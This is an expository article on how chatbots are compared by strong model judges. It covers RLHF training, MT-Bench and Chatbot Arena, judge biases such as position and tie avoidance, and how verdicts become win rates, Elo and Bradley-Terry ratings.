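# Pairwise evaluation of chatbots by strong model judges, and comparisons with systems trained by RLHF

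## How chatbots are trained and why they are compared by preference

In pairwise evaluation with a model judge, two chatbots answer the same question, and another language model, the judge, reads both answers and picks the better one. Researchers collect these verdicts over many questions and turn them into a win rate or a ranking. The method spread in 2023, usually with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, as the judge. Many of the chatbots tested were small ones that university groups had built cheaply and released for anyone to download. Some of these seemed to come close to ChatGPT, OpenAI's commercial chatbot. Whether they really did depends partly on how each was made and partly on what it means to measure a chatbot by preference instead of marking its answers right or wrong.

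### From base model to chatbot

A large language model begins as a base model, which its developers train only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous quantity of text. LLaMA-13B, a base model that Meta released in 2023, has 13 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and learned from about a trillion tokens. A base model has absorbed a great deal of information, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question. It may just as well continue with three more questions, as a web page might. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting web text and following a user's instructions are different objectives. Their paper describes how OpenAI trained a base model to follow instructions, producing InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

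OpenAI started with supervised fine-tuning, which continues a model's original kind of training on a small set of example conversations. About 40 contractors, picked with a screening test, wrote the answers they would want to see to some 13,000 prompts. OpenAI then trained the base model, GPT-3, on these examples.

Next, the contractors ranked between four and nine model-written answers for each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model with 6 billion parameters that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the reward. Only differences between rewards matter. If one answer's reward exceeds another's by d, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2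 gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the predicted probability of the choices people made as high as possible.

No human takes part in the last step. The chatbot answers about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. Because this training will eventually exploit flaws in the reward model, the team subtracts a penalty from the score that grows as the chatbot's token probabilities move away from those of the fine-tuned model it started from. The ranking, the reward model and the reinforcement learning together make up reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

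Contractors preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. They even preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT, which has less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. RLHF lowered scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, though mixing some of the original next-token training back in removed much of the loss. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and researchers. The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons.

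OpenAI trained ChatGPT in much the same way, starting from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. Trainers ranked alternative replies from their conversations with the chatbot, and OpenAI used the rankings to build reward models and ran several rounds of PPO. GPT-4 was also trained with RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how the field has since expanded around RLHF into a broader suite of "post-training" techniques. The label "trained by RLHF" therefore fits the ChatGPT of 2023 better than it fits a commercial model of 2026.

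### Open, commercial and imitation models

ChatGPT and GPT-4 are commercial systems, and OpenAI keeps their weights (another word for parameters) private and sells access over the internet. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms the use of RLHF but omits the model's size, hardware, data and training details, citing competition and safety. An open model is one whose weights can be downloaded, whether it is a base model or has gone through every stage of training, including RLHF.

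In early 2023 outsiders had a good open base model, LLaMA, but no team of contractors. A cheap alternative was to collect a commercial system's answers and fine-tune an open model on them, which *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) calls model imitation. Developers can imitate a single skill, such as answering questions about Wikipedia, or try to imitate everything the system does, as they did with Alpaca, Vicuna and Koala, three well-known chatbots of that spring.

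Alpaca and Vicuna were trained on quite different data. Alpaca's training set held 52,000 single exchanges, with answers averaging about 65 tokens. Vicuna's makers used conversations that people had posted on ShareGPT, a website for sharing ChatGPT sessions. For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained their versions of Vicuna on a cleaned set of 125,000 conversations, with answers of about 373 tokens. The longest training run took around two days on eight graphics processors. This cost very little compared with building ChatGPT, which is why Vicuna drew attention when its makers put its quality at 90% of ChatGPT's.

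Such imitation models were trained only by supervised fine-tuning, with no ranking of their answers and no reward model. But the answers they learned to copy came from a system trained with RLHF, so they indirectly picked up the contractors' preferences through the way ChatGPT opens a reply, orders its points and sums up. The parity claims of 2023 depended on how much of ChatGPT's ability they had acquired along with its manner.

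### What multiple-choice tests left open

Language models were usually compared by exam, and to some extent still are. The best-known exam in 2023 was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 academic and professional subjects. A program can mark it in moments, and nobody can dispute the marks. But the training that turns a base model into a chatbot may hardly affect the score on such a test. OpenAI gave GPT-4 the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams, and it averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after, so its ability to pass exams came from the base model.

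Zheng and colleagues found something similar in LLaMA and models derived from it. They tested each model on MMLU and also had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to 80 open-ended, two-part questions on a scale of one to ten.

| Model | Fine-tuning text | MMLU | GPT-4's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2% | 2.74 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million tokens | 37.3% | 5.95 |
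| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million tokens | 47.1% | 6.00 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0% | 2.61 |
| Vicuna-13B, all conversations | 370 million tokens | 52.1% | 6.39 |
| GPT-3.5 | not public | 70.0% | 7.94 |

Fine-tuning on three thousand well-chosen conversations more than doubled the 7B model's grade from GPT-4 but added only two points on MMLU. Using the full set, about 75 times as much text, added another ten points on MMLU and barely changed the grade. Two models in the table tie on MMLU at 47%, yet GPT-4 gave one 6.00 and the other 2.61. Zheng and colleagues conclude that tests like MMLU cannot effectively tell a chatbot from its base model. This slightly overstates the case, since fine-tuning on all the conversations raised the 7B model's MMLU score by twelve points. The table shows that MMLU and GPT-4's grades measure different things, but it includes no human grades, so it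 can't show whether people agree with GPT-4.

Chatbots are compared by preference partly because of what people use them for. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted prompts from OpenAI's customers, open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%, while classification and question answering, which most public tests cover, made up about 18%. A request for a short story about a bear who goes to the beach has no single correct answer. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, so they help little when two good answers may share hardly any words.

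Zheng and colleagues open their paper by comparing LLaMA-13B with Vicuna-13B, the chatbot made from it. They gave both models an MMLU question about what happens when the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, buys bonds in the secondary market. Both correctly chose the option that the money supply will increase, so MMLU would have scored them equally on this question. The researchers then asked the models to explain, with three examples, how this affects the user's daily life. LLaMA-13B repeated that the Federal Reserve buys bonds to increase the money supply. Its three examples were increasing the money supply, increasing it and lowering the discount rate, and a garbled combination of the two. Vicuna-13B wrote a short, orderly answer with a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred Vicuna's answer, as almost any reader probably would.

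In the example, Vicuna's paragraph on interest rates contains a mistake that the paper does not mention. It suggests that rates on mortgages and car loans may go up when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. According to standard economics, these purchases raise bond prices and lower yields, which tends to make borrowing cheaper. GPT-4 nevertheless described the answer as relevant and accurate. Vicuna's answer was still much better than the other one, so the verdict stands, but a preference for one answer over another does not show that the preferred answer is true.

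### Why a model might stand in for people

The obvious way to measure preference is to ask people. To evaluate GPT-4, OpenAI showed human labellers one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5 for each of 5,214 user prompts, in shuffled order and without identifying the models. The labellers preferred GPT-4's answer on 70.2% of the prompts. Zheng and colleagues call human evaluation the gold standard, but also "exceptionally slow and costly".

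"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, and paid them $20 for judging 20 questions, or about $35 an hour. Six models make 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on 80 questions takes 1,200 comparisons. At that rate, having one person judge each comparison once would cost $1,200 and take about 34 hours. A seventh model adds another 480 comparisons, as does each new version of it. One reading of each comparison is not really enough, because two careful readers often disagree.

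Even with enough money, human evaluation works only if the raters understand what they are reading. Gudibande and colleagues had about 70 crowd workers compare answers to 255 prompts. They first removed every prompt that involved code or a language other than English, because the workers could not review those reliably.

Zheng and colleagues reasoned that models like GPT-4 could replace human judges because they have often been trained with RLHF and so already show strong alignment with human preferences. To write answers that people like, a model must have learned something about what people like, and perhaps it can apply this to answers written by others. RLHF itself already uses a reward model to judge answers. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested were able to predict the preferences of contractors they had not learned from in 69.6% of comparisons, not far below the rate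 of about 73% at which contractors agreed with each other. A general model such as GPT-4 is more convenient because it takes its criteria in plain English, needs no new training for a new kind of question, and returns an explanation with its verdict, whereas a reward model returns only a number.

However, the argument has gaps. Training a model to write answers that score well does not necessarily teach it to tell which of two answers is better. The RLHF raters were also fallible. If they tended to reward a confident tone, or missed mistakes like the one about interest rates, a model trained on their approval may have inherited the same weakness. Its agreement with people would then look strongest on the questions people judge wrongly.

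Model judges have nonetheless become common in research. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) found that fewer than 1% of text-generation papers at four major language-processing conferences used a model judge before 2023. In 2025, 46% used one and 43% used human evaluation, but only 16% checked a judge against human judgments. Companies have been more cautious, and *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that among practitioners with AI agents in use (systems that carry out multi-step tasks), 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 52% used a model judge. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes two uses of model judges besides comparison, which are providing rewards for training new models and filtering machine-written training data.

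## How a judge compares two answers

A verdict is a judge's decision on whether the first or second of two answers to the same question is better, or whether they tie. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) describes each judgment as a random function of (q, r_A, r_B, p, θ), where q is the question, r_A and r_B are the answers, and p is the prompt, the written instructions given to the judge. The settings, θ, include which model acts as judge, which answer comes first, and the temperature, which controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words. The output is A, B or tie. Because the function is random, the same inputs can give A on one run and B on the next. The result also depends on the prompt and settings, so a statement like "GPT-4 prefers Vicuna's answer" is incomplete without them. A verdict doesn't record how much better the winning answer was, so narrow and large wins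 get the same label.

### From the question to the label

Zheng and colleagues print the full prompt they used with MT-Bench, their set of 80 test questions. A program combines the instructions, the user's question and the two answers, in that order, into one text for the judge, and marks where each answer begins and ends. It labels the models Assistant A and Assistant B instead of naming them.

The judge's instructions are to be impartial and choose the assistant that follows the user's instructions and answers the question better. The prompt then lists six factors without weights: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It therefore doesn't settle which answer should win when the more detailed one is less accurate. Zheng and colleagues list combining several qualities into one decision as a limitation of their study.

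The prompt also contains warnings against favouring an answer for its position, its length or the name of its assistant, but these seem to have done little. Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, still tended to favour whichever answer was labelled "Assistant A". GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 52 of 80 questions with the full prompt, and on 50 when Zheng and colleagues shortened it, removing the warning about position and the request for an explanation.

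The judge writes a short comparison of the answers and then a label, which is the letter A, B or C (for a tie) in double square brackets. The explanation comes first because each token a language model writes depends on the text before it, so reasoning can influence a label only if it precedes the label. However, PandaLM and JudgeLM, two open models trained specifically for judging, give their decision before their explanation, as Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) note in *JudgeBench*.

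Finally, the program searches the reply for the bracketed letter and records it. If the judge omits the label, its reply gives no verdict, however sensible its comments. When Zheng and colleagues tried Vicuna-13B as a judge, it often wrote sentences such as "Answer A is better than answer B" instead of the label. Depending on the prompt, between 22.5% and 78.8% of its replies were in the wrong format.

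### Pairs, single scores and reference answers

Pairwise comparison is one of three methods that Zheng and colleagues describe. In single-answer grading, the judge scores one answer from one to ten, using the same six factors. In reference-guided grading, which can be combined with either of the other methods, the judge also sees a reference solution and checks the answer or answers against it.

Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as models are added, whether the judge is a model or a human, because n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. In June 2023 LMSYS, the research group behind Vicuna, evaluated 28 chatbots for its *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8*. Comparing all 378 pairs on 80 questions, with the answers in both orders, would take 60,480 calls to the judge. LMSYS published scores based on grading each answer separately, which takes 2,240 calls.

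*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) points out that a judge that prefers answer A to B and B to C does not reliably prefer A to C. This rules out using a sorting method, which would assume that A beats C and skip that comparison, ordering 28 answers with about 135 comparisons per question instead of 378. Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, looked for such inconsistencies in sets of four answers to the same question. With GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, as judge, 11.7% of the sets contained at least one. In most cases, the judge called A and B equal, and B and C equal, but preferred one of A and C to the other.

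A more common way to reduce the number of judgments is to compare every model with one fixed baseline. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, used an early version of GPT-4 as the baseline on 500 prompts. Each new model then needs 1,000 judgments, two per prompt, however many models are already on the list. However, the judge never compares two tested models directly.

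Single-answer grading has its own drawbacks. A judge may give two good answers 8 out of 10 each, even if it would prefer one when shown both together. Zheng and colleagues also expect absolute scores to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes, though they do not measure this. If a new judge is stricter and takes a point off every answer, its scores can't be compared with the old ones. In a pairwise comparison, the same strictness applies to both answers and largely cancels out.

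Reference-guided grading needs a reference answer, which most open-ended questions lack. It suits subjects like mathematics, where Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 solve the problem in a separate call and then inserted its solution into the judge's prompt. If that solution is wrong, the judge checks both answers against an incorrect reference.

### MT-Bench and its follow-up questions

Zheng and colleagues wrote the MT-Bench questions by hand, ten in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction (pulling information from a text), reasoning, mathematics, coding, science, and the humanities and social sciences. They identified these categories from what people typed into Chatbot Arena, their website where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots a question and vote for the better reply. Every question has two turns, so each model gives 160 answers.

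The second turn usually depends on the first. In one writing question, the model must write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence beginning with the letter A. In a mathematics question, it must find f(2) for f(x) = 4x³ − 9x − 14, then find an x for which f(x) = 0. Since f(2) = 32 − 18 − 14 = 0, a correct answer to the first part also gives an answer to the second, x = 2.

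Follow-up questions separate models that score similarly on the first turn. In LMSYS's results, GPT-4 scored 8.96 on first turns and 9.03 on second turns, while GPT-3.5 slipped from 8.08 to 7.81. Two chatbots built on LLaMA fell further, Vicuna-13B from 6.81 to 5.96 and WizardLM-13B from 7.12 to 5.59.

Two-turn conversations also make the judge's prompt harder to design, because it has to present two questions and four answers. Zheng and colleagues first tried judging each turn in a separate prompt. In one of their examples, the user asks for five ideas for turning famous paintings into interactive experiences for children, then asks for a concrete plan, with a budget, for "your second example". Assistant A's second example was Dalí's *The Persistence of Memory*, and A wrote a $5,000 plan for that painting. Assistant B wrote a plan for the *Mona Lisa*. GPT-4 assumed the *Mona Lisa* was the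 second example for both assistants, decided that A had planned for the wrong painting, and gave B the win.

To address this, the team put both full conversations into one prompt, first A's and then B's, and had the judge focus on the second question. The judge can then see what "your second example" refers to in each conversation. Zheng and colleagues report that this greatly reduced such mix-ups, though they give no count.

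### Asking twice

Judges tend to favour an answer because of its position, so a single verdict may reflect the order of the answers more than their content. Zheng and colleagues therefore call the judge twice, swapping the answers the second time. A model wins only if the judge prefers its answer both times, and any inconsistent result counts as a tie. The program has to match the letters to the models before comparing verdicts, because "A" means whichever answer came first, and a judge that replies "A" both times has picked a different model each time.

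One MT-Bench question was about etiquette when doing business in Japan. GPT-3.5 and Vicuna-13B each listed seven points, five of them on the same topics: greetings, business cards, punctuality, gifts and dining. GPT-3.5's other two points were about dress and learning a few Japanese phrases, while Vicuna's were about formal meetings and indirect communication.

GPT-4 judged whichever answer came first to be more detailed and wider in range. When GPT-3.5's answer came first, GPT-4 cited dress code and language as topics that Vicuna's answer lacked. When Vicuna's answer came first, GPT-4 cited forms of address, eye contact and communication style. Both explanations sound reasonable on their own, but in each one GPT-4 credited the first answer with its extra topics and ignored those in the second. Because GPT-4 picked a different winner each time, the final result is a tie.

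A tie is probably the right result for two such similar lists, but the rule would have produced one for any pair on which the judge gave conflicting verdicts. The final record does not show whether the judge rated the answers equal or contradicted itself.

Tan and colleagues combine the two runs differently. Every pair in JudgeBench, their test for judges, contains one correct and one incorrect answer, so a tie is never right. They count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win.

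| First order | Swapped order | MT-Bench rule | JudgeBench rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| X wins | X wins | X wins | X wins |
| X wins | tie | tie | X wins |
| X wins | Y wins | tie | counts as an error |
| tie | tie | tie | counts as an error |

The alternative is to ask once and choose the order at random. Suppose two models, X and Y, answer 100 questions. The judge prefers X's answer in either order on 40 questions, Y's on 20, and whichever answer comes first on the other 40. Asking twice, once in each order, gives 40 wins for X, 20 for Y and 40 ties. If each tie counts as half a win, X has a win rate of 60%. Asking once in random order gives X the same 40 wins and about half of the undecided questions, so its win rate is again about 60%, though chance typically moves this figure by about three percentage points either way. Random order takes half as many judgments and is right on average,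 which is why Zheng and colleagues consider it suitable for large numbers of questions. Its individual verdicts are less reliable, because 40 of the 100 depend on which order was chosen and the results don't show which 40. Zheng and colleagues asked twice in their own experiments.

### How the prompts changed

By 2024 the best chatbots had become so good that many ordinary questions no longer showed which was better. Li and colleagues built a harder test, Arena-Hard-Auto, by filtering 200,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena down to 500, most of them technical. They also changed the judge's prompt so that the judge must first write its own answer to the question, then compare both assistants' answers with it and correct any mistakes. Zheng and colleagues had already tried a similar instruction for mathematics and reasoning, and Li and colleagues applied it to every question.

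The criteria also drop depth and level of detail and add conciseness. The team no longer warns the judge about position and length, and relies on swapping the order of the answers instead. The judge now chooses from five labels instead of three, so it can call an answer slightly or significantly better, and a significant loss lowers a model's score more than a slight one.

Tan and colleagues compared the Arena-Hard prompt with a much plainer one on 350 pairs of answers, using GPT-4o as the judge. The plain prompt allows neither an explanation nor a tie. GPT-4o picked the correct answer in 50.9% of pairs with the plain prompt and 56.6% with the Arena-Hard prompt, a difference of 20 pairs. The prompts differ in so many ways that this gain can't be attributed to having the judge write its own answer first.

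Newer prompts often reuse material from older ones. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) kept the warnings about position, length and names almost word for word, along with the bracketed letters. It replaced the six broad factors with a single criterion, how well each answer followed a list of formatting instructions, and had the judge check the instructions one by one.

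*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) uses a shorter prompt. The judge chooses A, B or TIE and rates its own confidence. Software enforces the format, which avoids the trouble Vicuna had with labels. The prompt rules out ties "unless the responses are truly indistinguishable". The matching prompt for single answers covers helpfulness, accuracy, clarity and completeness, and the judge returns a whole number from 0 to 100 with no explanation. Zheng and colleagues also discouraged ties in 2023 by asking their human judges to use the tie button sparingly, but they did not include this request in their prompt for GPT-4.

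Prompt wording can change results. When Yagubyan switched between two prompts that meant the same thing, the majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases.

### When choices and scores disagree

If pairwise comparison and single-answer grading both measure quality, the answer that wins a comparison should normally have the higher score. Wang and colleagues checked this on 10,800 pairs of answers to questions from MT-Bench and Arena-Hard. They counted a contradiction when the lower-scoring answer won or tied, or when two answers with equal scores did not tie. On a five-point scale, the contradiction rate was 28.0% for GPT-4o and 23.3% for Meta's open model Llama-3.1-70B. They attribute the contradictions mainly to the coarse scale, on which answers of different quality can both receive a 4. That can only be part of the explanation, because GPT-4o's rate was still 24.0% on a 100-point scale.

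Most of these conflicts are probably between a tie and a winner. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the first turns of MT-Bench by both methods, and the results matched on 70% of 1,138 votes. Both methods produced a winner on 662 votes, and the winner was the same in 97% of them. So only about 20 of the roughly 340 disagreements involved opposite winners. In the rest, one method gave a winner and the other a tie.

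Yagubyan thinks that when two answers have equal or nearly equal scores, the one a judge picks is often no better than the other. The study used 29 questions, each with two good answers, one from GPT-4o and one from the smaller GPT-4o-mini. Two small OpenAI models compared each pair 50 times and also scored each answer separately 50 times. The scores averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten. On a typical question, the two answers' average scores differed by only 0.19 points with one judge and 0.36 with the other, and across all the questions neither judge scored either model's answers significantly higher. Yet the judges kept picking winners in direct comparisons. Yagubyan concludes that pairwise choices amplify "non-existent quality differences".

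That claim is stronger than the results support. The significance test checks whether one set of answers was better overall, so it would find no difference if each set were better on half of the questions. The gaps on individual questions were small, but larger than chance would produce. Repeated scores for the same answer varied by about 0.6 points, so with 50 scores per answer, two equally good answers would differ by about 0.1 on average. The judges' scores therefore contained slight preferences, but the pairwise verdict doesn't show how slight they were.

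Tripathi and colleagues have better evidence that judges pick a winner when two answers are tied. They took answers that followed every formatting instruction, which a program could verify, and made them more assertive, wordier or more flattering without breaking any of the instructions. Formatting was the only criterion, so the correct verdict was always a tie. Four open models gave the two versions equal scores in 85% to 93% of cases when grading them separately, but declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases when comparing them side by side, even though the prompt offered that option.

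However, judges can wrongly give two answers the same score. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), five model judges assessed 403 pairs of answers in which one made appropriate use of what the chatbot knew about the user and the other did not. When the judges scored each answer separately on a five-point scale, they rated the appropriate answer higher in 63.0% of pairs and tied the two in 35.9%. When they compared the answers directly, they chose the appropriate one 89.0% of the time. Separate scoring would have identified it in only about 81% of pairs even if coin tosses had settled the ties.

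These two results are compatible because seeing the answers side by side makes a judge more sensitive to any difference between them. This helps when the difference matters, but hurts when one answer only sounds more confident. Neither pairwise comparison nor separate scoring is safer in general. Reporting both is useful because a pairwise win should carry less weight when the two answers have equal scores than when there is a clear gap.

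How much the conflicts matter also depends on what the verdicts are for. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that judges are most inconsistent on close pairs, which are often the pairs that matter least for recovering a ranking based on human judgments. If so, the conflicts are less worrying for a rough ranking of thirty chatbots than for a claim that two particular models are close, which can depend on whether the judge scores a slight difference as a win or a tie.

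## How verdicts become scores and rankings

Comparing two chatbots on 80 questions produces 80 verdicts, but readers usually see a single number computed from them, such as a ratio of points, a share of questions won, or a chess-style rating. The same answers can make a model look almost equal to its rival by one measure and clearly worse by another, as happened with Vicuna in March 2023.

### Points and wins in the Vicuna evaluation

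LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), the blog post that introduced the chatbot, describes a test of 80 questions written by GPT-4, ten in each of eight categories. The categories included roleplay, coding, mathematics and rough numerical estimates. The team collected answers from Vicuna-13B and four other models: the base model LLaMA-13B, Alpaca-13B, ChatGPT and Google's Bard. For each question, they put Vicuna's answer and one other model's answer in one prompt, and GPT-4 scored both out of ten for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. LMSYS then added up the scores.

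| Rival | Rival's total | Vicuna's total | Lower total as a share of the higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 | 74% |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 | 83% |
| Bard | 664 | 655.5 | 99% |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 | 92% |

Dividing one model's total by another's gives a relative score. Vicuna's total was 638 and ChatGPT's was 693, so Vicuna's relative score was 92%, the basis for the headline claim that it had 90% of ChatGPT's quality. ChatGPT averaged 8.7 points per question and Vicuna averaged 8.0.

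LMSYS also counted the questions on which GPT-4 rated Vicuna's answer as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. These made up 45% of the 80 questions, so ChatGPT won the other 55%, or 44 questions. The post does not separate Vicuna's wins from its ties. If a tie counts as half a win, Vicuna's win rate was between 22.5% (if the 45% were all ties) and 45% (if they were all wins).

A model's share of points can differ widely from its share of questions won. LLaMA earned 74% of Vicuna's points, but GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. Vicuna's 92% should therefore be compared not with zero but with the 74% that a base model could earn while losing almost every time.

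Ratios of marks out of ten are not meaningful because the scale has no natural zero, just as 20°C is not twice as warm as 10°C. If GPT-4 had marked more strictly and taken five points off every answer, the winner of each question and the gap between the two answers' marks would be the same. But Vicuna's score relative to ChatGPT's would fall from 92% to 81% (238/293), and LLaMA's relative to Vicuna's from 74% to 38% (113/294).

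Relative scores also don't show how the points are spread across questions. A model that scores 8 on every question against a rival's 9 has a relative score of 89% and a win rate of zero. If a model instead beats its rival 9 to 8 on nine questions and loses the tenth 1 to 10, both total 82 points, so the relative score is 100%, but the first model's win rate is 90%. Unlike the win rate, the relative score reflects the size of that one failure, which may matter more than nine slightly better answers.

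Vicuna's total in the table ranged from 638 to 704 depending on the rival, although its answers were the same each time. That 66-point range is larger than the 55-point gap between Vicuna and ChatGPT. GPT-4 evidently gave Vicuna higher scores when the rival's answer was weak than when it was strong, so the scores are relative to the rival even though they look like independent grades.

LMSYS explained in a note marked with an asterisk that the 90% figure came from "a fun and non-scientific evaluation with GPT-4". It also warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics, which were among the test's categories. It did not consider the method rigorous or mature, because language models are prone to hallucinate, or state false things as fact.

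### Win rates need a baseline

AlpacaEval, a popular leaderboard also from 2023, reports win rates instead of points. Its 805 instructions come from five earlier test sets, including Vicuna's. For each instruction, a judge compares the tested model's answer with the baseline's once, with the two answers shown in random order. The win rate is the average of these preferences, and identical answers count as half a win for each model.

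The first version used GPT-4 as the judge and text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, as the baseline. ChatGPT won 86.1% of its comparisons and Vicuna-13B won 70.4%. The current version, 2.0, uses the later GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. It scores answers by the probability that the judge assigns to each one rather than counting whole wins, so an answer given a probability of 0.6 counts as 0.6 of a win. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports a win rate of 5.8% for Vicuna-13B on this version's leaderboard.

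Vicuna's win rate fell because it faced a much stronger opponent and a different judge, not because the chatbot had become worse. A win rate therefore means little unless both the opponent and the judge are named. The leaderboard now shows a win rate corrected for answer length by default. AlpacaEval's developers recommend the benchmark for quick checks during development but advise against relying on it for high-stakes decisions, such as whether to release a model.

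### Elo and Bradley–Terry ratings

A win rate describes results against one opponent. On Chatbot Arena, visitors compare many different pairs of chatbots, and a model that happens to meet weak rivals will win more often. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) dealt with this by borrowing the Elo system from chess. Each model has a rating, R, and the expected probability that A beats B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

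Under the Elo system, the probability that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their ratings. If A is 100 points ahead, the probability is 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or about 64%.

| Rating lead | Expected win rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

In the first Arena ranking, which used 4,700 votes by visitors, Vicuna-13B had a rating of 1169 and LLaMA-13B had 932. This 237-point lead means Vicuna should win about 80% of comparisons between the two. LMSYS found that such predictions matched the actual win rates relatively well.

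The Elo system updates ratings after every comparison. A's new rating is R_A + K(S_A − E_A), where E_A is the expected result from the formula above, S_A is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a loss, and 0.5 for a tie), and K sets the size of the step. With K at 32, a model rated 100 points above its opponent gains 11.5 points for a win and drops 20.5 for a loss.

Updating in this way makes the ratings depend on the order of the results. Suppose A and B both start at 1000 and win one comparison each. If A wins first, the ratings become 1016 and 984. B's win then moves 17.5 points, because B is rated lower, and leaves A at 998.5 and B at 1001.5. B finishes ahead only because its win came second. Giving more weight to recent games makes sense for chess players, whose strength changes, but not for chatbots with fixed weights.

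Chatbot Arena's developers therefore turned to the Bradley–Terry method, as Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, recount. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952. Each model has a strength, s, and

P(A beats B) = e^(s_A) / (e^(s_A) + e^(s_B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by e^(s_A) gives 1/(1 + e^(s_B − s_A)), the same curve that OpenAI used for its reward model. It is also the Elo curve in different units, since one unit of strength equals about 174 Elo points. Unlike Elo, the Bradley–Terry method fits all the results at once, finding the strengths that would make them most probable, so the order of the results has no effect.

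The method can also predict results for pairs that were never compared directly. If A beats B on 64 of 100 questions, the odds are 64 to 36, or 1.78. If B beats C equally often, the odds that A beats C are 1.78 × 1.78 = 3.16, or a win rate of 76%. On the first AlpacaEval leaderboard, ChatGPT's win rate of 86.1% against the baseline corresponds to odds of 6.2, and Vicuna's 70.4% to odds of 2.4. Dividing 2.4 by 6.2 gives odds of 0.38, an expected win rate for Vicuna over ChatGPT of about 28%. AlpacaEval used different questions and a different prompt from LMSYS's direct comparison, but this estimate falls within the 22.5% to 45% range implied by that comparison, and it gives a very different impression from "90% quality".

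When every model has met the same opponents equally often, ratings add little to a count of wins. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, found that ratings and win counts mostly produced the same order. When models are compared only with a single baseline, a Bradley–Terry rating is the win rate on another scale.

### How Arena-Hard weighs its verdicts

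To choose the prompts for Arena-Hard-Auto, Li and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo check each candidate for seven qualities, including specificity, domain knowledge, complexity and the need for technical accuracy. They discarded prompts with fewer than six, along with topics that had low average scores, then took two prompts from each of 250 topics. The current version, Arena-Hard v2.0, has 500 hard prompts and another 250 for creative writing.

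| | Prompts | Baseline | Judge | Verdicts per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 805 | text-davinci-003 | GPT-4 | one, random order |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | one, random order |
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 | GPT-4, March 2023 version | GPT-4 Turbo | two, one per order |
| Arena-Hard v2.0 | 500 hard, 250 creative | o3-mini (hard), Gemini 2.0 Flash (creative) | Gemini 2.5 or GPT-4.1 | two, one per order |

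The two parts of v2.0 can rank the same models in opposite orders. In the results printed in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 75.7% on creative writing, while OpenAI's o3-mini, set to reason at length, scores 55.5%. On the hard prompts, o3-mini with the same setting leads by 66.1% to 51.1%.

An Arena-Hard score is a win rate in which strong preferences count more than slight ones. Yorke (2026) explains in *Behind Aggregate Scores* that a tie counts as half a win, a slight preference as one win, and a strong preference as three. A model with 60 slight wins and 40 strong losses has won 60% of the verdicts, but its weighted score is 60/(60 + 120), or 33%. The weighting restores some of the information about margins that a simple win rate discards. However, the weight of three is a convention, and a judge that gives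 "significantly better" verdicts more readily will produce more extreme scores.

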